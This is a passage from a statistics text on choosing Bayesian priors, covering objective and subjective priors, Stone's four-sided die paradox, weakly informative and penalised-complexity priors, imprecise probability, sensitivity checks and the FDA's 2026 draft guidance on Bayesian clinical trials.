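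Goldstein thinks that an "objective" analysis replaces the real question with an easier one, roughly what a stranger new to this planet would conclude from Harry's results. He accepts this when the sample is so large that any reasonable prior gives the same answer, or when the subject is so new that researchers are in the stranger's position. Subjective and objective Bayesians agree on more than one might expect from their labels. Kadane (2006) points out in *Is "Objective Bayesian Analysis" objective, Bayesian, or wise?* that James Berger calls subjective analysis "indispensable".

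Goldstein still worries about how the name "objective" affects people who are not statisticians. He cites the trial of a mother wrongly jailed for killing her two sons, at which the paediatrician Sir Roy Meadow put the chance of two cot deaths in such a family at one in 73 million. That figure apparently came from squaring one in about 8,500, which treats the deaths as unrelated. Goldstein fears that an analysis with "uninformative" priors on the key parameters could contain essentially the same error, and that few readers would find it.

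In *Inferential Models*, Liu (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from outside subjectivism. He accepts that formal priors often produce excellent intervals, but he credits this to the calibration of the procedure and does not think it shows that the prior objectively describes anyone's uncertainty. The clinic's Jeffreys prior depended on which of its two trials the analyst started with, and Liu finds the same problem within a single experiment. He considers the correlation ρ between two measurements, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The sums and differences of the pairs act as two independent data sets. Jeffreys's rule gives a prior proportional to 1/(1 + ρ) for an analyst who starts with the sums, 1/(1 − ρ) for one who starts with the differences, and a third prior for one who takes both together. Liu advises analysts to specify a prior that records real knowledge or to use a method that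 needs no prior.

### Stone's four-sided die

Subjectivists also have an example in which a flat prior fails the test of coherence. Mervyn Stone published it in 1976, and Kass and Wasserman retell it. A four-sided die has faces marked a, b, A and B. Someone tosses it many times and writes the results in a row, erasing both symbols whenever an a is next to an A or a b is next to a B. The person hides the remaining string, tosses the die once more, adds the result under the same rule, and shows the new string to a statistician, who must judge whether the last toss erased a symbol.

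For any hidden string, exactly one face erases the last symbol, so the probability of an erasure is 1/4. Suppose the statistician sees aa. Either the hidden string was a, and the toss added a second a, or it was aaa, aab or aaB, and the toss erased the last symbol. Each of these four strings had the same chance, 1/4, of turning into aa. A flat prior over strings therefore makes them equally probable, and the posterior probability of an erasure is 3/4. The statistician would get 3/4 for any non-empty string.

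If he trusts that figure, he should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the last toss erased a symbol. The ticket pays a quarter of the time whatever the hidden string was, so he loses 45 cents a ticket on average. Eaton and Freedman (2004), in *Dutch book against some 'objective' priors*, explain that this kind of clash, which Stone called strong inconsistency, is generally equivalent to a Dutch book. They construct one against the Jeffreys prior for covariance matrices, which describe how several measurements vary together. In Stone's example the flat prior is also the right Haar prior, which the invariance school favours, but strings of this kind violate the condition under which Stone had proved that prior safe.

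For the same reason as with the engineer's timer, the flat prior cannot be defended here as shorthand for a very wide proper one. Take a proper prior that is uniform over all strings of up to M symbols. For any particular observed string, the posterior probability of an erasure is 3/4 once M is large enough. But each extra symbol triples the number of strings, so about two-thirds of all strings of up to M symbols have exactly M. However large M is, the observed string will then have M or M + 1 symbols about two-thirds of the time. In those cases the posterior probability of an erasure is zero, because the hidden string would have had to be longer than M. The flat prior gives the same answer as the proper one only in the other cases, when the observed string has fewer than M symbols. Under the proper prior, the average over all observed strings is 1/3 × 3/4 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/4, as it should be.

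Druilhet (2017), in *On the Flatland paradox and limiting arguments*, gives the objective Bayesian reply. A flat prior over strings favors longer strings, giving length k + 1 nine times the weight of length k − 1. If length is the parameter of interest and the particular string is a nuisance parameter, the reference prior is flat on length and uniform over the strings of each length. For a string of k symbols, the one possible predecessor with k − 1 symbols then has three times the combined weight of the three with k + 1, so the probability of an erasure is 1/4. This prior is also improper, so Druilhet blames the choice of the flat prior and not its infinite mass.

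He adds that a proper prior gives little protection. A statistician who believes that the string has about a hundred thousand symbols might set M at several million to be safe, and he would still answer 3/4 for every string he could expect to see. A subjectivist can accept this, because nobody who expects about a hundred thousand symbols also believes that the length is probably exactly M. Druilhet's repair worked because someone noticed that length mattered, which was easy because the original answer clashed with the obvious one of 1/4. He concludes that no automatic method can choose a prior in the absence of information.

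### Beautiful parents and weak data

Most analysts with real data know far more than Stone's statistician. *Penalising model component complexity* (Simpson, Rue and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of an adult's height and weight. A researcher may have no opinion about a particular person, but a sensible prior gives no probability to a height of five metres or a weight of two kilograms. A weakly informative prior uses knowledge of this kind.

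*The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) discusses a 2007 paper based on a survey of about 3,000 Americans. That paper reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have daughters, with a standard error of 3.3 points. But about 48.5% of births are girls in nearly every population, and race, the mother's age and the season of birth shift that figure by about half a point or less. The table shows the results of analysing the survey with three priors, each centred on no difference.

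| Prior on the difference | Estimate, in percentage points | Probability that attractive parents have more girls |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 8 ± 3.3 | 0.99 |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 points (weakly informative) | 0.2 ± 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.1 points (fully informative) | 0.007 ± 0.1 | 0.53 |

Invariance would not have helped here. All the birth rates lie close to one half, so a prior that is flat on log-odds gives nearly the same result as one that is flat on the percentage. The problem is that any flat prior treats a difference of 10 percentage points as just as plausible as one of 0.1. If the real difference were 5 points, the same 3,000 people would be plenty to estimate it, and a flat prior would do no harm. Gelman and his co-authors conclude that nobody can judge a prior without knowing what data it will be used with.

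### Building a prior for a drug's effect

Suppose the clinic knows from thousands of earlier patients that 30% recover without treatment, and wants a prior for the effect of a new drug. It first needs a scale on which people can judge the size of an effect. Trials often report an odds ratio, the factor by which a drug multiplies the odds of recovery. Its logarithm is convenient because zero means no effect, and doubling the odds is as far from zero as halving them.

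Next, the analyst decides which values would be absurd. An odds ratio of 50 would raise recovery from 30% to 96%, and hardly any drug works that well. A normal prior for the log odds ratio with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 puts about 95% of its mass between odds ratios of 0.02 and 50. The spsurv package uses the same prior as its default for effects on survival (*Using the spsurv R package for semi-parametric time-to-event analysis*, 2026).

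The third step is a prior predictive simulation. The analyst draws a few thousand effects from the prior, adds each to the untreated log-odds of −0.85, converts the sum back to a recovery rate, and checks whether the rates are realistic. If too many are absurd, she narrows the prior and tries again. The table compares four candidate priors, and its last two columns show what each implies if the first four treated patients all recover.

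| Prior on the log odds ratio | Share of simulated drugs that cure under 1% or over 99% of patients | Median odds ratio after 4 recoveries in 4 | Probability that the fifth patient recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 100 | 96% | about 10³⁰ | 0.998 |
| Cauchy, scale 2.5 | 32% | about 300 | 0.94 |
| Normal, standard deviation 2 | 3% | 15 | 0.83 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.01% | 4 | 0.63 |

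The first, "vague" prior implies that nearly all drugs cure either everyone or no one. After four recoveries, it gives a 50% probability that the drug multiplies the odds of recovery by more than a number with 30 zeros. A completely flat prior on this scale would give an improper posterior.

The Cauchy prior was an early weakly informative default. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues, 2008) recommended it for regression coefficients, with the predictors rescaled so that one default could serve for all of them. Its heavy tails allow strong data to override it, but they also generate many drugs with impossibly large effects. The 2017 paper raised the same doubt about the half-Cauchy, another heavy-tailed default, used for standard deviations.

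Simulation is most useful when a model has many parts, because priors that look reasonable one at a time can imply implausible outcomes together. Suppose a patient's log-odds of recovery are the sum of 20 effects, each with an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Their total has a standard deviation of about 9, and 61% of simulated patients have a chance of recovery below 1% or above 99%.

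The choice between the last two rows of the table still matters a good deal with four patients, and excluding absurd values does not settle it. *Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another* (2012) gives a formal measure of how much less informative one prior is than another. An analyst can use it to look for a prior that is, say, 50% less informative than her real beliefs. But many priors qualify, and the paper gives no criterion for choosing among them.

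### Penalising complexity

Simpson and colleagues wanted a general recipe for priors, so they start from a simple "base model" and make the prior density fall as the model moves away from it. For example, when recovery rates may differ between hospitals, σ can be the standard deviation of the hospitals' log-odds of recovery. In the base model σ is zero and all hospitals have the same recovery rate.

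The distance from the base model is the square root of twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and in this case it is proportional to σ. The density falls by the same factor for each further unit of distance, which makes it an exponential density, λ exp(−λσ). The analyst supplies one judgement, an upper bound U that σ should exceed with only a small probability α. Since the exponential prior gives exp(−λU) for that probability,

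λ = −ln(α)/U

If recovery averages 30%, σ = 1 would mean that 95% of hospitals have recovery rates between 6% and 75%. Someone who gives a larger spread than that a probability of 1% gets λ = 4.6, and half the prior mass then lies below σ = 0.15. Because the rule applies to the distance between models, it gives the same prior whether she works with σ, σ² or 1/σ². The resulting prior leans towards simplicity, so data must earn any extra variation between hospitals. (How such priors for group-level variances compare in simulations is a separate question.)

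Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about "Penalising model component complexity"*, welcomed the proposal but doubted that it rests on firm principles. They regard the choice of base model as a personal judgement that usually depends on how the analyst parametrised the problem. The divergence between two models also depends on which comes first, and the construction fails if the order is reversed. Simpson and colleagues defend their direction because a preference for simplicity is itself one-sided. They claimed only that their priors were "useful, understandable, conservative, and better than doing nothing at all", not that they were unique. *Wasserstein complexity penalization priors* (2023) develops a related class of priors from a different measure of distance.

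### Whose knowledge, and at what cost

A sceptical regulator and the drug's inventor will exclude different values. Goldstein argues that a published analysis should give the conclusions that follow from each reasonable view in the field. Early-phase clinical trials already do something similar. *Bivariate Prior Specification for Bayesian Decision Making in Early Phase Clinical Trials* (2026) sets a sceptical prior by fixing the probability it gives to an effect above a threshold, and an enthusiastic prior by fixing the probability it gives to one below.

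For example, a sceptic might centre the prior on no effect, with a 5% probability that the drug more than doubles the odds of recovery. An enthusiast might centre it on a doubling, with a 5% probability that the drug does harm. If a trial then estimates a log odds ratio of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.4, the sceptic's probability that the drug helps rises from 0.5 to 0.93 and the enthusiast's from 0.95 to 0.995, so they disagree much less than before.

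Experts are also prone to overconfidence. People tend to make their 90% ranges too narrow, and expertise does not reliably correct this. An expert who states half the standard deviation she should gives her prior four times the weight it deserves. An overconfident person's probabilities can still be perfectly coherent. Draper (2006), in *Coherence and calibration*, therefore asks that Bayesian work, all of which he considers subjective, also be calibrated, so that events given a probability of 90% happen about 90% of the time. A weakly informative prior allows for such errors because it is deliberately wider than the expert's own view.

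Eliciting beliefs takes time, and Kass and Wasserman judged in 1996 that formal elicitation methods had had little influence on practice. Some parameters are also hard to have beliefs about. Simpson and colleagues quote Martyn Plummer, who wrote the Bayesian software JAGS, as saying "nobody can express an informative prior in terms of the precision", which is one over the variance.

Goldstein replies that the effort is worthwhile where the answer matters. Working with the telecommunications company BT, his group turned software testers' beliefs about likely faults into a Bayesian model and used it to find eight tests that were together more efficient than the 233 the original team had designed. He also thinks that analysts specify more than they need to. His alternative, Bayes linear analysis, uses only means, variances and covariances. A doctor who specifies only a mean recovery rate of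 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.11 gets an estimate of 0.46 after one recovery in four patients, the same as with the full Beta(10, 10) prior.

The easier alternative is a default prior, but defaults can become conventions. Simpson and colleagues complain that analysts often copy a prior from an earlier paper and treat its publication as a justification. They mention a prior for variances that remained in wide use after the software manual that had popularized it changed its advice. Weakly informative priors may also become a convention. *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications* (2022), which recommends them when few machine parts have failed, also cites a call to make them the new default for all Bayesian estimation.

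A default that is weakly informative for one question can be almost flat for another. The normal prior with standard deviation 2 excludes most impossible drug effects, but in the survey of attractive parents it gives a probability of 0.99 that they have more daughters, the same as the flat prior. Jeffreys also came to treat priors as conventions, but a weakly informative default is easier to criticise, because anyone can simulate from it and compare the result with what they know.

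### Priors from past results

Another way to choose a default prior is to base it on the sizes of past effects. In *A Proposal for Informative Default Priors*, van Zwet and Gelman (2022) collect many similar studies, estimate the distribution of the signal-to-noise ratio (the true effect divided by the study's standard error), and use that distribution as the prior for the next study. Their collections include 86 replication studies in psychology and 178 late-stage clinical trials.

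The main purpose of these priors is to correct exaggerated estimates. If the true effects in a field follow a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of k standard errors, the best estimate of an effect is the observed one multiplied by k²/(k² + 1). With k = 1, the best estimate is half the observed effect, and a journal that publishes only statistically significant results will print effects that are twice their true size on average. A flat prior makes no correction. Gelman complains in *What's wrong with Bayes* (2019) that it gives odds of five to one that an effect is positive even when the estimate is one standard error above zero, which is hardly distinguishable from noise.

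If the prior is scaled by the standard error, more data never reduce its influence. A trial with four times as many patients has half the standard error, so it gets a prior half as wide, and the analyst shrinks its estimate by the same proportion. Lindley's objection to Jeffreys applies here too, since what someone believes about a drug should not depend on the size of the trial. A defender can answer that researchers choose the size of a trial with the likely effect in mind, so the size gives some information about the effect. That argument is reasonable for a typical study from the collection, but weak for a drug on which the analyst has other evidence.

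A prior for the effect itself avoids this problem. In a 2022 blog post, *priors for meta analysis*, van Zwet reports the distribution of average effects across the Cochrane reviews, a large library of pooled medical trials. It is bell-shaped with heavy tails, centred on zero, with a scale of 0.52. If that figure refers to log odds ratios, as is usual for outcomes such as recovery, about 95% of average effects have odds ratios between 0.2 and 5. Using this prior after four recoveries in four, the clinic would give the fifth patient a 0.60 probability of recovery, compared with 0.83 under the normal prior with standard deviation 2. Van Zwet finds that such priors change little for most of the Cochrane reviews, because the pooled data are already fairly strong.

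van Zwet (2019), in *Default prior for psychological research*, lists the obstacles to taking priors from the literature. It is extra work, publication bias distorts the published record, and it is unclear how wide the collection should be. A prior for a new heart drug could come from all clinical trials, all heart drugs or only drugs of the same type, and each collection gives a different answer. The principle of indifference needed someone to choose the list of possibilities, and a prior from past results needs someone to choose the list of studies. At least other analysts can inspect that list and argue about what belongs on it.

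## Sets of priors and sensitivity analysis

Analysts end up with a single distribution whether they take a prior from a formal rule, their own beliefs or past results. The statistician Peter Walley argued in a 1991 book that a single distribution cannot distinguish knowledge from ignorance. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times may give heads a probability of 0.5, and someone who applies the principle of indifference to an untried drug may give the same probability that it works.

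Walley instead kept a set of priors and reported the lowest and highest probabilities they give, an approach known as imprecise probability. Both are 0.5 for the well-tested coin, but they could be 0 and 1 for the untried drug. De Finetti and Savage assumed that a person has one fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if a patient recovers. In Walley's theory, the lower probability is the most she would pay for the ticket, the upper probability is the least she would sell it for, and at prices in between she may decline to trade.

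In the 1980s James Berger argued for sets of priors on different grounds, calling his position the robust Bayesian viewpoint. Because nobody has the time or precision to specify a prior exactly, he argued, an analyst should check whether her conclusion holds under every prior consistent with what she has specified. Berger's set exists because the prior is only partly specified, whereas Walley thought a set can fully describe what someone believes.

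### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Learning is impossible if the set contains every possible prior, which is the obvious choice for representing complete ignorance. Suppose one of the clinic's four patients recovers. A prior equivalent to a million imaginary patients, nearly all of them failures, still gives the fifth patient almost no chance of recovery, while one equivalent to a million successes makes recovery almost certain. The range of probabilities for the next patient's recovery stays at 0 to 1 however many patients we observe, because the set always contains priors strong enough to outweigh the data.

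In a 1996 paper about drawing marbles from a bag, Walley avoided this by fixing the weight of the priors and leaving their centres free. He called the result the imprecise Dirichlet model, after the distribution that extends the Beta family to more than two outcomes. For a success probability, the set contains every Beta(st, s(1 − t)) prior with t between 0 and 1. Each is worth s imaginary patients, of whom a share t recovered. After k successes in n trials, such a prior gives the next trial a success probability of (k + st)/(n + s). Letting t run from 0 to 1 gives the range

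k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s)

| Data | Range for the next patient, s = 1 | Range for the next patient, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No patients yet | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 recovery in 4 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.50 |
| 0 recoveries in 10 | 0 to 0.091 | 0 to 0.167 |
| 100 recoveries in 400 | 0.249 to 0.252 | 0.249 to 0.254 |

The width of the range is s/(n + s), so it falls to half its starting value after s patients. When none of ten patients recover, the range is 0 to 0.167, which includes the estimates from the Haldane, Jeffreys and flat priors.

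Unlike the principle of indifference, the model gives results that do not depend on how the possible outcomes are listed. If the clinic splits "not recovered" into "unchanged" and "worse", equal weight on the three outcomes lowers the fifth patient's probability of recovery from 2/6 to 2/7. The range from the imprecise Dirichlet model stays at 0.17 to 0.50 because it depends only on the number of recoveries and the number of patients.

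Data can narrow the range of predictions from this set because the set does not represent complete ignorance. Walley calls it near-ignorance. Before any data, the priors give the next patient any chance of responding between 0 and 1, but they share some other constraints. With s = 2, every prior in the set gives a probability of at most 1/3 that the first two patients will have different results. Someone who thought the drug worked for about half of patients would put that probability near 1/2, so the set excludes her view before anyone has been treated.

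Near-ignorance also stops working when the clinic cannot observe recovery perfectly. Suppose a laboratory test reports recovery in 2% of patients who are still ill. Some priors in the set put nearly all their mass close to p = 0. With perfect observation, a single recovery rules out p = 0 and shifts their mass away from it. With the faulty test, every reported recovery could be an error, and however many patients the clinic tests, the set contains a prior so concentrated near 0 that, under it, they are all probably errors. The lowest probability that the next patient will truly recover therefore stays at 0, even if every test so far has reported a recovery. If the test also misses some recoveries, the highest probability stays at 1 for the same reason, and the range never narrows.

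Nothing in the theory determines s. Walley suggested values of 1 or 2. One argument for 1 is that it reproduces the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval with at least 95% coverage for every value of p. The interval's limits are the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit among the 95% credible intervals from the priors in the set. For one recovery in four, they are 0.006 and 0.81, while the flat prior gives 0.05 and 0.72. A larger s is more cautious, but nobody can say how much caution is appropriate under ignorance, so the choice of s is a convention. Jeffreys's rule was later defended as a convention too.

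The range may also be too wide to settle a decision. If 30% of patients recover without treatment, a range of 0.17 to 0.50 does not determine whether the fifth patient should have the drug. The range fairly describes what four patients can establish, but the clinic still has to decide whether to treat the fifth.

### When evidence widens the range

New evidence can widen a range of probabilities. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied this effect, called dilation, in 1993. Suppose the analyst tosses a fair coin without looking at it. Her probability of heads is exactly 0.5, and her probability that the first patient will recover ranges from 0 to 1. A nurse who knows both results then tells her whether they match, meaning heads and recovery or tails and no recovery. Whichever answer the nurse gives, the analyst's probability of heads now ranges from 0 to 1.

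If q is the probability of recovery, the probability of heads and recovery is q/2, and the probability of tails and no recovery is (1 − q)/2. A match therefore has probability 1/2 whatever q is. The probability of heads is q given a match and 1 − q given no match. Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the new probability of heads, whichever report she hears. She therefore knows in advance that the nurse's report will replace her precise probability of heads with a vacuous one.

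Before the nurse's report, she would pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Afterwards, if she pays only what the lowest probability justifies, she would pay nothing. She should therefore be willing to pay a few cents to avoid hearing the report, whereas a Bayesian with a single prior never expects to lose by receiving free information.

Defenders reply that the widening is correct. Once she hears "match", heads and recovery are the same event, so she cannot have a precise probability for one and a range for the other. An analyst with a single prior keeps heads at 0.5 only if she had already given recovery a probability of 0.5, which she may have had no reason to do. This explains why the range widens, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to listen.

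### Neighbourhoods of a chosen prior

Most analysts who use sets start from one prior and examine others near it. Berger and others often used the contaminated class, which contains every mixture

(1 − ε) × (the chosen prior) + ε × (any distribution at all)

With ε = 0.1, the analyst keeps 90% of the weight on her prior and lets the other 10% follow any distribution. The posterior probability of a hypothesis is highest when all of that 10% is on the value the data support best among those where the hypothesis is true, and lowest when it is on the best-supported value among the rest. For the doctor with the Beta(10, 10) prior, the probability that the drug works for fewer than half of patients is 0.66 after one of four patients recovers. Across the contaminated class, it ranges from 0.59 to 0.71, which is reassuring.

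The class can also show a conflict between the prior and the data. If only one patient in 20 had recovered, the probability that the drug works for fewer than one in ten patients would range from almost 0 to 0.98. This range is wide because the doctor's prior made that result very improbable, so a little contamination near a 5% recovery rate can outweigh the doctor's prior.

Wasserman showed in 1996 that this kind of robustness conflicts with the use of improper priors. The conflict appears in the trial that estimated a log odds ratio of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.4. The table uses normal priors centred on zero, each with 10% contamination.

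| Standard deviation of the chosen prior | Probability that the drug helps | Range over the contaminated class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.21 to 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.003 to nearly 1 |

A vaguer prior gives less probability to data near the actual result, so a contaminating spike near the data more easily dominates the posterior. In the limit of a flat prior, the posterior probability ranges from 0 to 1 for any positive ε. An analyst could avoid the limit by adding a proper contaminating distribution directly to a flat density, but the answer would then depend on the flat density's arbitrary height.

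The arithmetic works better with a density-ratio class, which contains every prior whose density, up to a constant multiple, stays between the chosen density and, say, twice that density. The posterior odds of any event can then change by at most a factor of two, even if the chosen prior is flat. But if the chosen prior is improper, every prior in the class has infinite mass too, so the class excludes all proper priors. In the survey of attractive parents, every prior in a density-ratio class around the flat prior gives a probability of at least 0.98 for more daughters, whereas the weakly informative prior gave 0.64. The class gives a narrow range only because it excludes every prior that reflects knowledge of birth rates.

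### Checks on a single prior

In practice, analysts usually report one posterior and then check how far it depends on the prior. One common check is the prior's effective sample size. Ji (2026) explains in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that for a Beta prior this is usually the number of imaginary patients. It measures the prior's weight but not its direction. Beta(18, 2) and the doctor's Beta(10, 10) both count as 20 patients, but after one recovery among four patients, the first gives an estimate of 0.79 and the second 0.46.

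For other kinds of prior, the effective sample size can depend on the value of the unknown parameter. A normal prior with standard deviation 2 on the log-odds of recovery is equivalent to data from about one patient if the recovery rate is near 50% and about five if it is near 5%, because each patient's result gives less information about the log-odds when recovery is rare.

Another check is to rerun the analysis with different priors. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested several kinds of AI dialogue meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and its analysis used normal priors centred on zero with standard deviations of 10, 20 and 40. For one kind of dialogue, the Bayes factor in favour of no difference from the baseline rose from 4.56 to 9.11 to 17.70. For the dialogue without facts, the Bayes factor in favour of a difference fell from 38.5 to 9.33. Every comparison pointed the same way under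 all three priors, but the strength of the evidence changed up to fourfold. (The section on hypothesis tests explains why width has this effect.)

Rerunning an analysis under different priors tests only the priors that someone thinks to try. All three priors in that study had the same shape and centre. *From priors to performance* (2026), on clinical trials that borrow data from earlier studies, tested a wider range. It compared normal priors of several widths with a heavy-tailed Cauchy prior, and also varied the prior on how heavily to discount the earlier data. Varying one prior at a time can still miss a combination of priors that changes the result.

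In 2024, Noa Kallioinen and colleagues published power-scaling, a check that takes less computation. The analyst raises the prior density to a power slightly above or below 1, which strengthens or weakens the prior, and estimates the new posterior by reweighting the random draws the computer has already made. Raising the Beta(10, 10) prior to the power 0.5 gives Beta(5.5, 5.5), and raising it to the power 2 gives Beta(19, 19). After one recovery in four, the estimates are 0.43 and 0.48. The analyst then does the same to the likelihood. If scaling the prior and scaling the likelihood each change the posterior, the prior and the data probably conflict. If scaling the prior changes it but scaling the likelihood hardly does, the data are probably weak compared with the prior.

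Whether power-scaling detects sensitivity to the prior depends on the scale in which the analyst wrote the model, the kind of dependence that occupied Jeffreys. A flat density raised to any power is still flat, so an analyst who works with p will detect no influence from a flat prior on the clinic's result, even with four patients. On the log-odds scale, the same prior is a bell-shaped curve, and raising it to the power 0.5 gives the Jeffreys prior and lowers the estimate from 0.33 to 0.30. Power-scaling also does not move the centre of a normal prior, so it detects a badly placed one only if the data are strong enough to contradict it.

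A result can depend on the prior without anyone having made a mistake. Data from four patients cannot settle much, and a sensitivity analysis is working properly when it shows this. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2026) discuss research on gravitational waves, where data are often too scarce for different priors to converge on the same posterior, and ask when this lack of convergence is a real problem for knowledge.

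### What drug regulators ask for

The most detailed official advice on these checks for new medicines is *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a nonbinding draft that the US Food and Drug Administration released on 12 January. It covers trials whose main conclusion about a drug rests on a Bayesian analysis.

The FDA says a non-informative prior is designed to use no external information and that no method of constructing one is universally preferred. Often the data overwhelm such a prior. But the agency warns that when the data carry little information about a parameter, the prior may put weight on values that everyone knows are unlikely and may strongly affect the estimates. It also advises companies to work out what their priors imply when a parameter is expressed on another scale.

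The FDA suggests skeptical priors where closely related drugs have failed, or where a new drug is unlikely to improve much on an existing one, but notes that they have not been standard practice. In a trial with interim analyses, skeptical priors also guard against stopping too soon, because a lucky early run of recoveries must be more extreme to outweigh the prior.

The FDA wants companies to document the influence of any prior they use. They should report the effect that the prior alone would predict and its effective sample size across the plausible range of outcomes, and compare both with the figures for a non-informative prior. They should also plan analyses with a range of reasonable alternative priors and report how much the conclusions change. The agency advises against measuring a prior's influence by the increase in the false positive rate, because that rate assumes the drug has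 no effect, whereas the borrowed information suggests that it probably has one.

Trials in children show why the amount of borrowing matters. The FDA points out that a prior built from adult results at full strength would often meet the criteria for success before any child had taken part. The agency describes one remedy, a mixture of an informative prior and a non-informative one, which should borrow less when the children's results differ from the adults'. How well this works depends on the spread of the non-informative part. Suppose adult trials give a log odds ratio of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. This prior gets half the weight, and a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation 100 gets the other half. If a trial in children then gives −0.4 with a standard error of 0.4, the weight on the adult data *rises* from 0.50 to 0.86. The result was very unlikely under the adult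 prior, but even less likely under the vague prior because that prior was spread so thinly. With a standard deviation of 2 for the second part, the weight on the adult data falls to 0.11, as intended.

Al-Faruque (2026), in *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs*, reports that PhRMA, the main US drug industry group, thought the requirements might discourage companies from using non-informative priors. PhRMA argued that because such priors contain less information, "there is less information to justify and check", so the FDA should set separate expectations for each kind of prior. BIO, which represents biotechnology companies, worried more generally about the burden of documentation and sensitivity analyses.

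PhRMA's argument is reasonable when a large trial estimates a single effect. With a flat prior and a normally distributed estimate, requiring a posterior probability of benefit above 0.975 is the same as the conventional one-sided test at 2.5%, so there is little to check. The argument is weaker for small trials and for parameters such as the variation between hospitals. A company may intend its prior to be non-informative in these cases, but only a sensitivity analysis can show whether it is.

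The agency would consider comments received by 13 March before starting on the final version (Federal Register, 2026). No final version had replaced the draft by September 2026, when *bayprior* (2026), which describes software for preparing such submissions, still cited it. The European Medicines Agency already expects companies that extrapolate from adults to children to quantify how much information the prior contributes. It expects to publish a paper on Bayesian methods in 2028, according to Nafie in *RWE Collaborative Comment Letter on Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials*.

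### Turning a prior into data

The FDA's draft guidance defines a prior as the information available before a study, rather than as someone's belief. In *considering some anti bayesian arguments in the context of fda draft guidance* (2026), a group of statisticians welcomed this definition and pointed out that conventional trials also use prior information, for example to choose the sample size. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) reports that Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist and statistician, worries that researchers could use priors to steer results towards the outcome they want.

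To address the same danger, Oke (2026) recommends in a September review, *Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them*, that researchers justify informative priors from the empirical literature instead of one expert's opinion, and that they translate each prior into the data it is equivalent to. Readers can then examine those data as critically as they would the trial itself.

The sceptic's prior, centred on no effect with a 5% probability that the drug more than doubles the odds of recovery, has a standard deviation of 0.42 on the log odds ratio, and so a variance of 0.18. In a trial with two large, equal groups, where recovery is rare and A patients recover in each group, the estimated log odds ratio has a variance of about 2/A. The sceptic's prior is therefore equivalent to a trial in which about 11 patients recovered in each group, and a reader can ask whether anyone has seen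 that much evidence. The weakly informative prior with standard deviation 2 is equivalent to half a recovery in each group, which is much easier to accept.

Comparing variances shows how much of the posterior comes from the prior. The new trial had a standard error of 0.4, so its variance was 0.16, close to the sceptic's prior variance of 0.18. The prior supplies 47% of the information in the sceptic's posterior. Someone who saw only the final probability of 0.93 that the drug helps would not know how much the prior contributed.

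Oke also recommends a reference analysis that leaves out informative priors, and would treat a Bayesian analysis as a supplement to the conventional one. Comparing the two shows readers what the prior has added, but it can mislead them if they assume the reference analysis is neutral. In the survey of attractive parents, the reference analysis gives a probability of 0.99 that they have more daughters. The weakly informative prior is equivalent to a survey of well over 100,000 people that found no difference. Birth records cover far more people than that, so in this case the analysis that includes the imaginary survey is more realistic than the one that leaves it out.

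## One unknown and few observations

The choice of formal prior hardly mattered for the clinic's 400 patients, whose estimated recovery rate was about 0.25 under all of them, but it did matter for the first four patients. The usual defence of a vague prior, that the data will soon outweigh it, therefore failed for the smaller sample. A theorem gives the conditions under which data make the prior irrelevant.

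### The large-sample theorem

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes the posterior for an unknown θ, whose true value is θ₀, as the number of independent observations n grows. The posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate (the value of θ that makes the observed data most probable), with variance 1/(n I(θ₀)), where I is the Fisher information from one observation. The largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of values tends to zero. The prior does not appear in the limit, so when n is large, analysts with different priors reach nearly the same posterior, and their 95% credible intervals are also approximately 95% confidence intervals.

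The theorem requires a correct model whose likelihood changes smoothly with θ. The true value must lie inside the range of possible values, not on its edge. The prior density must be continuous and positive around the true value, because no amount of data can move probability to values that the prior excludes. The number of unknowns must stay fixed or grow slowly. *Semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorems from Stein's method* (2026) covers some models in which the number of unknowns grows with the data, but it assumes far fewer than n/ln n unknowns, which is about 67 for 400 observations.

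The prior's influence on the estimate of an unknown mean shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by μ on average, individual falls vary around μ with a known standard deviation of 10, and the analyst's prior for μ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the sample mean. With n patients, the formula in *The Counter-intuitive Non-informative Prior for the Bernoulli Family* (Zhu and Lu, 2004) gives the prior mean a weight of (1/25)/(1/25 + n/100), or 4/(4 + n), so the prior counts as much as four patients. In the table, the average observed fall is 8, which is also the estimate under a flat prior.

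| Patients | Weight of the prior | Estimated fall | Distance from the flat-prior estimate | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 36 | 0.10 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 396 | 0.01 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The prior's weight shrinks roughly like 1/n, while the posterior standard deviation shrinks only like 1/√n, so the shift caused by the prior becomes small even compared with the remaining uncertainty. The general theorem works similarly. With enough data, the likelihood is so narrow that any smooth prior is almost constant across it.

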